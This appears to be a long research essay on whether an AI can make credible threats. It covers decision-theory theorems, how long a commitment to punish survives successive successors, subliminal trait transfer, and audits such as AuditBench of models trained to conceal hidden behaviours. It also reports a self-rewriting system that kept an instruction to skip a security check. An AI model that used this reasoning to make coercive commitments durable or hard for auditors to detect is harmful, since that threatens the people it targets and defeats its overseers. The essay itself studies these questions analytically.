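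If policy fairness holds, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. Policy fairness is the only assumption the proof needs, and it means that how well a policy does depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. Suppose a threatener is considering a policy of rewriting itself so that it will carry out its threat after a refusal. Under another policy, it only pretends to rewrite itself, in a way that nobody outside could tell from the real thing, and then carries out the threat after a refusal anyway. The two policies produce the same behaviour, so by fairness they are worth the same. The same argument applies to any other policy that involves self-modification.

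Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent plans everything in a single calculation. No part of it has to trust another, so the Vingean principle never applies. They turn to UDT 1.0 instead. Their first theorem about it combines policy fairness with policy coordination. Policy coordination states that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. This rules out the trap with the buttons, but it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what a theorem about trust should explain.

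Their next theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones.

| Assumption | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite changes the agent's response to exactly one other situation and can't force a further rewrite |
| Fine-grained fairness | Rewriting itself to act a certain way later is worth the same as pretending to, and acting that way anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | For any two situations, the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the second action to its own calculation of the best pair as by specifying the pair itself |
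| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the action it will find best in the second situation also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to |

To see how the proof works, suppose a threatener is about to send its demand and could rewrite itself so that it must carry out the threat if the target refuses.

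1. By fine-grained fairness, installing the rewrite is worth the same as pretending to install it, on the supposition that the threatener will execute after a refusal anyway.
2. Pretending now and executing later is one pair of actions, so it is worth no more than the best pair whose first action is not a rewrite.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the threatener expects to do at least as well as that best pair if its later self calculates the second half.
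4. By action coordination, its later self will arrive at the second half simply by choosing the best response to a refusal.
5. By knowledge of decision procedure, the threatener is already certain that its later self will choose in this way, so supposing it adds nothing.

The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action available now. The argument doesn't require the threatener to know what its later self will do, so it satisfies the Vingean principle, at least in form. A variant in an appendix assumes that when the agent learns its response to one situation, this never changes which response it thinks best in another. This simplifies the proof, but it is a strong assumption for a threatener whose arming and firing depend on each other.

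### What the theorems give a threatener

Under all the theorems, the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, but an indifferent agent might do it anyway. The theorems also apply to an updateless agent whose policy is to walk away or never to make threats, because they cover whether an agent keeps its way of choosing, not which policy it chooses. Even if an AI could prove that it satisfied every assumption, a target would still have to ask whether the AI's starting beliefs favoured a policy of carrying out its threats.

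Those beliefs might well favour something else. Targets can use UDT too, and Soares and Fallenstein use a case of ordinary blackmail to argue that a target's best policy is to refuse, since a blackmailer that foresees the refusal has no reason to start. A threatener that expects to meet many such targets will put *a* below one in six, and under UDT it will then walk away.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and describe the limits they place on self-modification as severe. In their model, a rewrite can change only one response and always works, whereas an AI that builds a successor replaces all its responses at once and may make mistakes. They suspect that some limit of this kind will remain in more realistic theorems, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

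The assumption of faith in joint argmax is also hard to accept. Without knowing what its later self will do, the threatener has to rate that self's success at least as highly as if it did know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. This is especially awkward for a threat, because the later self may have to find a way around defences that the target hasn't built yet. Overestimating the later self's success wouldn't violate the assumption, so an overconfident threatener would satisfy the theorem, leave its later self unbound, and see the threat fail.

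The proof also requires the agent to hold beliefs about its own expectations. The 2013 system of probabilities about probabilities could support such beliefs without contradiction, but nobody can compute it.

### Targets that react to how the threatener thinks

Policy fairness means that others respond to what an agent does, not to how it decides, which Yudkowsky has called its "ritual of cognition". Punishing agents for walking east would be fair, because any agent can walk another way, but punishing them for running on one kind of processor or for being written in C++ would not. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because otherwise an environment could punish agents simply for staying as they are.

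Schwarz doubts that defenders of functional decision theory can dismiss awkward cases as unfair. In a scenario called Newcomb's Revenge, a demon tries to detect what an agent would do in Newcomb's problem, then offers the agent two boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other closed. The demon puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and otherwise leaves it empty. Everyone takes both of the demon's boxes, so people disposed to take one box in the original problem get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, where the predictor favours the opposite disposition. A commenter replies that situations in which others reward trustworthiness are common in real life, while vengeful demons are rare.

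Newcomb's Revenge doesn't break policy fairness as Demski and colleagues define it. A policy covers every situation the agent might meet, including Newcomb's problem, so the demon is responding to the agent's behaviour in another situation. Which disposition does better then depends on how likely each situation is, as the commenter points out. A threatener may meet something similar. If other agents refuse to trade with anyone whose policy includes carrying out threats, they are reacting to the policy, so the theorem for UDT 1.1 still holds, but the lost trade may make threatening a bad policy.

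A target breaks fairness if it treats two threateners differently even though both would behave in the same way. Suppose a target concedes to a threatener that has visibly removed its ability to reconsider, but refuses one that would carry out the threat after thinking it over. The second threatener gets nothing. If it hard-wired its response, it would get 10 and lose 1 to the modification, a net gain of 9. It therefore strictly prefers to modify itself, so the theorem's conclusion fails along with its fairness assumption.

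Such a target may care only about what the threatener will do, without being perverse or spiteful. It may be able to check a simple circuit but not a mind, and for a target with limited powers of prediction, the way a threatener thinks is evidence of how it will act. The proof assumes that a real rewrite and a pretended one look the same from outside, but a target that can inspect the machine's workings may be able to tell them apart. An updateless AI that faces ordinary, limited targets may therefore want a visible commitment for much the same reason as Schelling's house buyer.

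The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs only the assumption that self-modification earns no special reward, so it still holds if the environment unfairly penalizes self-modification. For example, if a target is more stubborn towards threateners that have rewritten themselves, rewriting becomes less attractive, and the agent still has no reason to do it.

### Commitments made before much thought

An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best according to its starting beliefs. In textbook problems those beliefs are sensible, but an agent with limited computing power has worked out very little when it starts. Demski and colleagues model such an agent as a logical inductor, whose early beliefs can be almost anything. They call this starting point "terrible" and conclude that the commitments an agent would endorse from there are basically arbitrary.

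For the running threat, the agent's decision depends on a, the chance of a concession if the policy is to execute. An agent that starts with a at 0.9 values the policy at 8.8 and will carry out refused threats, while one that starts with a at 0.05 values it at −1.4 and will walk away. The difference may come only from the order in which the agent did its first calculations. The agent may later learn far more about how targets behave, but if it is strictly updateless, it won't use that knowledge to revise its policy.

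The obvious remedy is to let the agent think before it settles on a policy. In the hostage case that can undo the threat, because the AI learns of the refusal only by reasoning, and if it thinks for long enough it will discover the refusal before it settles. If its starting beliefs already include the refusal, a is zero, executing is worth −2, and even an AI that follows UDT will walk away. But if the AI settles too early, its judgement is noise, and it may be tempted to do this when it has rivals, so that they have to take its policy as given.

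Demski and colleagues use a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives you $100 if the coin lands tails and you would have paid on heads. Someone who has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, but before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads.

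They then change the coin to one with an unknown bias, and let you watch some practice tosses first. You should take those tosses into account exactly when the predictor does so in working out its reward. If it considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If it averages over what you would have done after any practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the tosses you saw and always pay.

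A threatener would need the same flexibility. It should use what it now knows about targets if the target's answer depends on what the threatener would do given that knowledge, and set the knowledge aside if the target based its answer on how the threatener would behave whatever it learned. Demski and colleagues want an agent that likewise uses the results of its own thinking unless it has a good reason not to, which would reduce the effect of a bad start.

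They don't yet know how to build one. It isn't clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking. They propose using the agent's complete list of beliefs, but a statement describing that list is far longer than any statement the agent currently has beliefs about. Unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat offers a way to handle such long statements. An earlier attempt with Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for this setting, but they don't consider it very good, and it didn't lead to a theorem about trust. They conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough. In the outline of a research stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Abram Demski still describes fundamental unknowns about how one agent can trust another.

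Anyone who is told that an AI is updateless, and so will carry out its threats without being bound, should ask at what stage of its thinking the AI settled on that policy and what it believed about its targets at the time. An AI produced by training may never have had such a stage, because nobody gave it a distinct set of starting beliefs on which to base the choice.

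## Estimating how well a commitment survives later changes

Suppose an AI is ready to punish a refusal on the day it sends its demand, either because it has bound itself or because its own reasoning leads there. Value drift could still undo this before the time comes to act. The retention rate, r, is the probability that one step of learning, retraining or replacement leaves the commitment intact. If r is the same at every step and losses are independent, the commitment survives n steps with probability

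rⁿ

When r is 0.99, this gives the earlier figure of a 37% chance of lasting 100 handovers. The chance falls below 25% at the 138th handover, and the target in the running example then does better to refuse. When r is 0.999, the chance after 100 handovers is still about 90%.

Each step in the estimate is a change to the executor, however much time passes between changes. Copying a file exactly carries almost no risk, so an executor that nobody alters for a century may be more likely to keep its commitment than one that rewrites itself every night for a year.

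### Shared errors, spare copies and a stored original

The formula treats losses as independent, but one design flaw can affect every step. Suppose an assessor thinks a threatener is equally likely to have used either of two designs, one that never loses the commitment and one that loses it in 2% of steps. The average loss rate is still 1%, but the chance of lasting 100 steps is now 0.57, because the first design always keeps the commitment. In the long run, the commitment's survival depends mostly on which design the threatener used.

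A threatener could also run three separate lines of successors. The table shows the chance that the threat is still in force after 100 steps if each line loses the commitment in 1% of steps on average.

| Arrangement | Chance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One line, independent losses | 0.37 |
| One line, with even odds of either design above | 0.57 |
| Three lines, any of which may execute alone | 0.75 |
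| Three lines, two of which must agree to execute | 0.30 |
| Two must agree, and the majority repairs the third after every step | 0.97 |
| The same, but one loss in ten hits all three lines at once | 0.88 |
| One line, compared with a stored original after every step | 0.999 |

Letting any one of the three lines execute alone raises both q and f. If each line has a 1% chance of mistaking a concession for a refusal, a target that concedes faces about a 3% risk that the threat is carried out anyway. Requiring two lines to agree reduces that risk, but without repairs it makes the threat less likely to be carried out after a refusal than a single line would, because after 100 steps each line has probably lost the commitment. Regular repair makes the two-line rule more reliable than a single line, but only to the extent that the lines don't share errors. Three copies of one neural network, retrained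 on the same data, will probably share many errors.

The last row assumes that each comparison has a 90% chance of finding a missing commitment and restoring it. If one check misses a loss, the next will probably catch it, so the chance that the commitment survives hardly declines with time. If the check can never detect one loss in ten, that chance drops to 0.90. A successor may also switch the check off if it can, and the stored original may not fit a successor with a different design.

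### Why a capable agent would protect its goals

So far we have assumed that the agent doesn't control r, but a capable agent might work to keep r high. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal. An agent that loves books resists becoming one that enjoys burning them, because it expects that fewer books would survive. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "goal-content integrity".

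Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument that a rational agent will preserve its goals in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates its future. An agent that judges the future by the goals it will have then would adopt a goal that is trivial to satisfy. An agent that uses its present goals, but doesn't foresee how a rewrite would change its behaviour, is indifferent to being rewritten. The argument holds for an agent that uses its present goals and foresees the consequences of a rewrite.

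This only partly helps a threatener, because such an agent protects a commitment only to the extent that it serves or is one of the agent's goals.

### Why it may fail to pass them on

An agent that wants to keep its goals may not know how. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that aligning a more capable successor with its own goals would be roughly as hard for an AI as aligning AI with human goals is for people.

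In Salib's example, AI1 makes paper clips and is considering whether to build a more capable AI2. It could give AI2 a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scored AI1's behaviour in training. If the formula credits each machine only for the clips it makes itself, the two become rivals for metal. They could share a score instead, but training doesn't reliably produce a system that values what the score measures. AI1 got its rewards by bending metal, so it may have come to value bending. AI2 may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would then make more paper clips than AI1, but AI1 would see the outcome as a disaster. AI1 also can't copy its real goal into AI2, because it doesn't know how to find that goal in its own weights.

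Researchers have observed this failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, if an executor's training examples of refusal were all written messages, it might learn to punish the message and ignore a target that silently does nothing.

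Exact copies need no retraining, but Salib points out that a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" turns copies into competitors, because each copy wants to bend the metal itself. A commitment to punish "whoever refuses me" has a related flaw, because the copy would take "me" to mean itself, and nobody has refused the copy.

Salib concludes that an AI that understood all this would decline to improve itself. Whether an AI declines depends on the order in which it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, seeing that an improved AI could threaten its goals, and aligning an improved AI. The last column of the table below applies Salib's six orders to a threat.

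| Order in which the capabilities arise | What the AI does | What happens to its commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Early successors may lose it unnoticed |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | Early successors may lose it; later ones can keep what is left |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | It lasts while the AI stands still, and successors can then inherit it |
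| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | The same |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | Successors can inherit it from the start |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | The same |

Salib thinks AIs will first be able to recognize the risk of self-improvement, then to improve themselves, and only later to solve alignment, because easier problems usually get solved before harder ones. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Aligned systems are also rare among capable ones, so a search for one will probably turn up many unaligned systems first. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could choose.

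That was when GPT-4 was current. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that now revise their own prompts and tools, and sometimes the procedure that generates the revisions. These systems don't refute the argument about what a goal-directed AI would choose, because people set them up to improve and Salib excludes tools that don't act on goals of their own. But the argument is a poor guide to how many changes a real system will go through, since improvement is going ahead while alignment remains unsolved.

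If Salib is right, an AI that makes a threat would protect its commitment by limiting how many times it changes. But it would then not improve while its target's defences did. It also could not always refuse to change, because, as Salib notes, people tend to stop running an old model once they have a better one.

### Whether a commitment to punish is more fragile than a goal

An agent can lose a commitment to punish through error, as it can lose a goal, but also through sound reasoning. Until the target answers the threat, an agent that reviews its own design has a reason to keep the commitment. After a refusal, punishing brings only a loss, so each later agent that reconsiders the commitment has a reason to drop it, and the commitment is lost if any one of them does.

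Using two retention rates is therefore better. Suppose r is 0.999 while the target is deciding, but 0.9 after a refusal, because one agent in ten reviews the instruction and deletes it. If the target takes 100 steps to refuse and execution follows one step later, the commitment survives with probability 0.81. If the target's defences delay execution until ten steps after the refusal, the probability falls to 0.32. So a threat that its maker can carry out at once is much more believable than one that needs a long campaign.

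The hostage case is worse for the threatener because, if the AI already knows that the distant civilisation refuses, the lower survival rate applies from the beginning. Thechance that the commitment survives 20 steps is then about 0.12.

A more capable successor isn't clearly more likely to carry out a threat. It makes fewer copying errors, but it is also more likely to notice that punishment no longer achieves anything.

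But an agent may value keeping commitments for its own sake. Omohundro suggested something like this: an agent might add to its goals a desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, to deter attackers who could see this desire. Bostrom similarly suggested that an agent might adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal. Suppose the agent values keeping its word at 5, and punishing a refusal loses it 2. Punishing then gives it a net gain of 3. If the agent considers deleting the value it places on keeping its word, it judges the deletion by its present goals, which include that value, so it expects to lose 3. Its reason for preserving its other goals therefore also applies to the value that leads it to carry out the threat.

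I find no flaw in that reasoning, but it asks a lot of the successor.

The successor has to value keeping promises that an earlier agent made, and value it more than what it loses by keeping them. If the target's defences raise the loss from punishing from 2 to 6, an agent that values its word at 5 will not carry out the threat. A general respect for commitments also leaves room for interpretation, so a successor might decide that the demand has lapsed. Like any other goal, this value also has to survive retraining, with the difficulties that Salib describes.

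### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

Experiments on language models mostly test the simpler question of whether a goal or habit lasts when the model isn't trying to defend it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news stories pushed them towards the other goal. With a plain instruction to maximise profit, drift scores ended between 0.51 and 0.93, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift). A more forceful instruction reduced drift considerably.

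In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64. The drift came more from failing to sell old holdings than from buying the wrong new ones. That is a bad sign for an executor, which would typically fail by doing nothing.

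Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the period of profit-seeking with filler text of the same length, drift mostly shrank. When they kept the period but replaced the model's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their own past conduct, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An executor that has waited through a long dispute has a long record of not punishing anyone, and it must break that pattern to carry out the threat if the target refuses.

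Newer models do better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model tested except GPT-4o mini. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Some other models identified the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. In the longest test that required a change of goal, they invested new money correctly but left the inherited holdings alone. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across the fund experiments.

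These results are evidence against treating losses as independent, because one agent's lapse can make the next agent's more likely. They are weaker evidence about how long a built-in commitment would last, because the goals came from written instructions that stayed visible to the agents, and the runs lasted dozens of steps.

### Dispositions that pass through training data

A model can also pick up a disposition from another model's output, even when that output is unrelated to the disposition. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats continues sequences of numbers. Researchers keep only the numbers and train a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

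In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference through ten generations of models, which is the closest thing to a measured retention rate. They trained a teacher model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the teacher generated, and used that student as the next teacher. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the first teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation.

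Average retention per step rose from 0.86 over generations one to five to 0.93 over the next five, so a constant rate doesn't fit these figures. If every generation had kept only 55.6% of the last one's tendency, about 0.3% would have remained after ten. Vo and colleagues can't say whether the trait would eventually vanish or settle at some low level. They also chose two of their three chains because those teachers produced plenty of usable data, so the figures may overstate retention in a typical chain.

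A tendency can weaken without disappearing. All three chains still mentioned owls at generation ten, but in answer to only 6, 7 and 9 of the twenty test questions. An executor with a 21% tendency to punish wouldn't necessarily carry out the punishment if it tried repeatedly, since it might fail every time in the same situation.

The closest match to "punish if refused" is a habit with a trigger. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained teachers to answer in French whenever a question included a female name, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. The teachers used French for 95.5% of such questions and the students for 23.5%, though individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. Neither used French without the trigger. If the habit is read as a threat, the students lost most of the teachers' reliability in carrying it out when triggered,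 but they never carried it out without the trigger.

A threatener would have little reason to rely on such leakage, because it could train each successor on the trigger directly, as the researchers trained their teachers, and might get close to 95%. The students' score is better evidence of what survives when nobody tries to preserve it.

Even that much usually requires a closely related successor. In a separate test by Dubiński and colleagues, skill at counting letters did not pass to a different base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. Among students that beat every control student, the median rise in the chance of naming the favoured animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same small model. When the two had different starting weights and had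 seen their training data in a different order, the median rise was 0.8 points.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and they call the effect an unstable channel. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

Repeated training could also strengthen a disposition, which might lead an executor to punish too readily. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven traits, including flattery and contempt for humanity, as models learned from their predecessors' output. The traits mostly held steady or faded. When the models trained on documents, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits grew reliably only when each model started from its predecessor's weights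 and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's.

Small changes in training had large effects. One trait, a superstitious optimism, grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but faded almost to nothing within six rounds when it learned from 26. A retention rate from one training run may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in the next.

Engineers who want to remove a commitment can't count on filtering the training data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that paraphrased text passed on a liking for dolphins, raising it by 18 to 19 percentage points whether the text was unrelated to the preference or contradicted it.

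Written instructions can persist too. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on a system that rewrites its own agents. Faulty test tasks led it to add an instruction to skip a security check on websites, and later versions kept the instruction even after further rounds on clean tasks. An instruction to carry out a threat might last for the same reason while the threat is unused, since ordinary work gives nobody cause to remove it. Once the target refuses the demand, however, following the instruction has a downside, which gives a reason to remove it.

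### Searching a model for a hidden commitment

Checking a successor against a stored original works only if the check can detect that a commitment has been lost, and engineers can deliberately remove a commitment only if they can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which collected the model's continuations of many varied pieces of text.

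The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

A threatener checking its own successor has an easier task than an investigator, because it knows what to look for and can simulate a target refusing its demand. Engineers searching for an unknown commitment are in a position closer to the investigator's. Conversation reliably exposed habits such as flattery, which appear in ordinary replies, but a commitment that takes effect only after a refusal may not appear there.

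A negative result can also mislead. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions from their tenth-generation models, the models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward the original teachers. The researchers needed those teachers to measure the shift, so someone who had only the latest model could have concluded that the trait was gone.

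## Asking whether the target can know that the successor will act

A threatener may have good reasons to trust its successor without the target knowing any of them. In the running example, the target loses 10 by conceding and 40 if harm follows a refusal, so it does better to concede only if the chance of execution is above 25%. The target doesn't know the true chance, q, so it has to rely on its own estimate, and q affects its decision only as far as that estimate tracks q.

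A threatener that doubles its successor's reliability gains nothing unless the target finds out. If the successor is certain to act but the target puts the chance at 10%, the target refuses, the successor does the harm, and both sides lose. If the target wrongly believes that a working successor exists, it concedes even though nothing would have carried out the threat.

### Commitments seen through noise

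Schelling's house buyer could show the seller a signed bet. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the advantage of committing first disappears if the other side observes the commitment with even a little noise.

Suppose the threatener decides in private whether to spend 1 on building an executor, and the target then receives a report that is right 99% of the time. If the target is sure that the threatener has built one, it will treat a report of "no executor" as an error and concede anyway. The threatener can then save 1 by not building. A target that foresees this will refuse regardless of the report. The only stable pair of fixed plans is therefore for the threatener not to build and the target to refuse, just as if there were no report.

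Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on considering only fixed plans. If the players may randomise, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to full commitment. The threat has one too. With a report that is 99% accurate, it has three equilibria:

| | Threatener builds | Target concedes after "executor" | Target concedes after "no executor" | Threatener's average gain |
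|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | never | never | never | 0 |
| Weak commitment | 0.3% of the time | 25% of the time | never | 0.03 |
| Nearly full commitment | 97% of the time | always | 90% of the time | 8.99 |

In the last row, the threatener builds so often that a report of "no executor" still leaves a 25% chance that there is one. This makes the target indifferent between conceding and refusing, and it concedes just often enough to make the threatener indifferent about building. The threatener gains almost the 9 it would get if the target's information were perfect. At 90% accuracy, the threatener builds only 75% of the time but still gains about 8.85. Below about 59% accuracy, this equilibrium disappears and the threatener never builds. The cut-off depends on the payoffs. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, puts it at 75% for Bagwell's original example.

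An experiment offers some evidence about which equilibrium an assessor should expect. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a similar game for money, with a new opponent each round. With 1% noise in the signal, 19 of 20 first movers committed in the fifth and last round. With 10% noise, 7 of 20 committed in the first round and 14 in the fifth. In a longer session with 10% noise, 9 of 11 committed in each of the last three rounds. Second movers mostly treated the signal as accurate, and first movers learned that they did.

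Theory gives less reason to expect this. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, modelled populations that learn by imitation or trial and error, and found that noise typically leads them to the outcome without commitment. A one-off threat is also more like the first round of the experiment than the fifth, and 10% noise did discourage commitment in the first round.

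### Executors with hidden instructions

If the target sees nothing, building an executor can't change its answer. The target can work out that the threatener saves 1 by not building, and refuse. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) reached a similar conclusion about delegates. Under standard conditions, a contract that outsiders can't see doesn't change the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes.

Katz also found an exception. A principal may write terms into a contract for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk with the delegate, and those terms may happen to make the delegate a tougher opponent. Similarly, an AI might build a successor that never goes back on its word in order to satisfy its trading partners. A target that knew about the trade could infer that the successor would keep its word, without seeing any instruction to carry out threats.

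*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes other situations in which hidden delegation helps. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate orders or incentives, whether the game might be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

The target may also be able to see that a delegate has been hired without seeing the contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer can offer a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6. A responder acting alone would accept $1, since rejecting leaves both with nothing. If the responder sends a hired delegate instead, the proposer can't read the delegate's contract, but can reason that nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts $1, because the responder could have done that for free. The proposer therefore offers $5. Koçkesen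 and Ok assume that the responder and delegate can't renegotiate once the game starts.

The same inference is weaker when a target sees a threatener spend heavily on a sealed machine, because a machine that does nothing is also worth paying for if the target believes it will carry out the threat. If a convincing dummy costs even slightly less than 1, the threatener prefers it whatever the target does. The dummy wins the same concession more cheaply, and if the target refuses, it spares the threatener the loss of 2. A sealed machine is good evidence only if faking it would cost more than building it. For an AI that needs a successor anyway, the fake may cost nothing, since the AI can build the successor for other work and say that it contains a commitment.

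### Agents that read each other's code

The target could avoid this guesswork by reading the successor's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz modelled this in 2004 with games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game that the causal agent played against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but in the ordinary one-off game both defect. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes Tennenholtz's solution, in which each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is the same as its own and otherwise defects. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's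 program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so both have reason to keep the original program.

This arrangement is fragile because adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead of matching. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate with each other, as do the proof-searching programs described earlier. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates".

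1. If there is a proof of A, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates. So □A → B, and for the same reason □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
3. The programs' proof system can establish step 2 just by examining their code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

The two FairBots can even be in different programming languages.

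The same circle can be set up for a threat. The threatener submits a program that carries out the threat after a refusal if it can prove that the target concedes. The target submits a program that concedes if it can prove that the threatener would carry out the threat. The three steps then prove that the target concedes.

The target has no reason to submit that program. If it submits one that always refuses, there is no proof that it concedes, so the threatener's program does nothing and the target loses nothing instead of 10. By contrast, a player who replaces FairBot with a program that defects against the other FairBot reduces their own payoff from 2 to at most 1. Proof supports cooperation because both players want the proof to exist, whereas a target would prefer that nobody could prove it gives in.

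The threatener could respond with a program that carries out the threat after any refusal, whatever the target's code. The target's best reply to that program is to concede. But the threatener's best reply to a target that always refuses is to walk away. Both pairs are program equilibria, and if each side submits the program from the equilibrium it prefers, the target loses 40 and the threatener loses 2.

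Tennenholtz's general result, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) restates, leaves the outcome just as open. Program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the other could limit it to. In the case of the threat, these payoffs cover every outcome between full concession and none, such as the target conceding half the time. Barasz and colleagues likewise note that outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs like theirs turn a game into a bargaining problem that their method doesn't solve.

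A target that reads code also has to decide what to do when it finds no proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If it can search only for proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of defection is that short. Similarly, a threatener could use an empty threat in obscure code to exploit a target that concedes unless it can prove the threat empty. If the target instead refuses unless it can prove that the threat would be carried out, the threatener has to make that provable.

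That burden is hard to meet for a real successor, because the target would need a proof that the successor will find a way to do the harm and will use it. The threatener may be unable to supply one. Barasz and colleagues assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code, which they call artificial. Code may also be deceptive. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs in such games, and both deceptive and cooperative strategies emerged.

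*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* models a less demanding case, in which each program receives only a belief about the other's code. If that belief doesn't depend on what the other player submits, the game becomes the ordinary one. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency sustained more cooperation. This result doesn't necessarily apply to threats, because it concerns a game in which both sides gain when each can read the other.

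### Why a target may refuse to look

Leskelä argues that threats are harder to make credible than deals, because many ways of showing one's intentions need some work from the other side. A trading partner will do that work for the sake of the trade, but a target may not be interested in a burdensome process to verify a threat. Human institutions also make deals easier to enforce than threats. A kidnapper, for example, could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. If AIs jointly built an arbitrator to verify commitments, Leskelä hopes they could also bar its use for extortion, since on average that would benefit them all.

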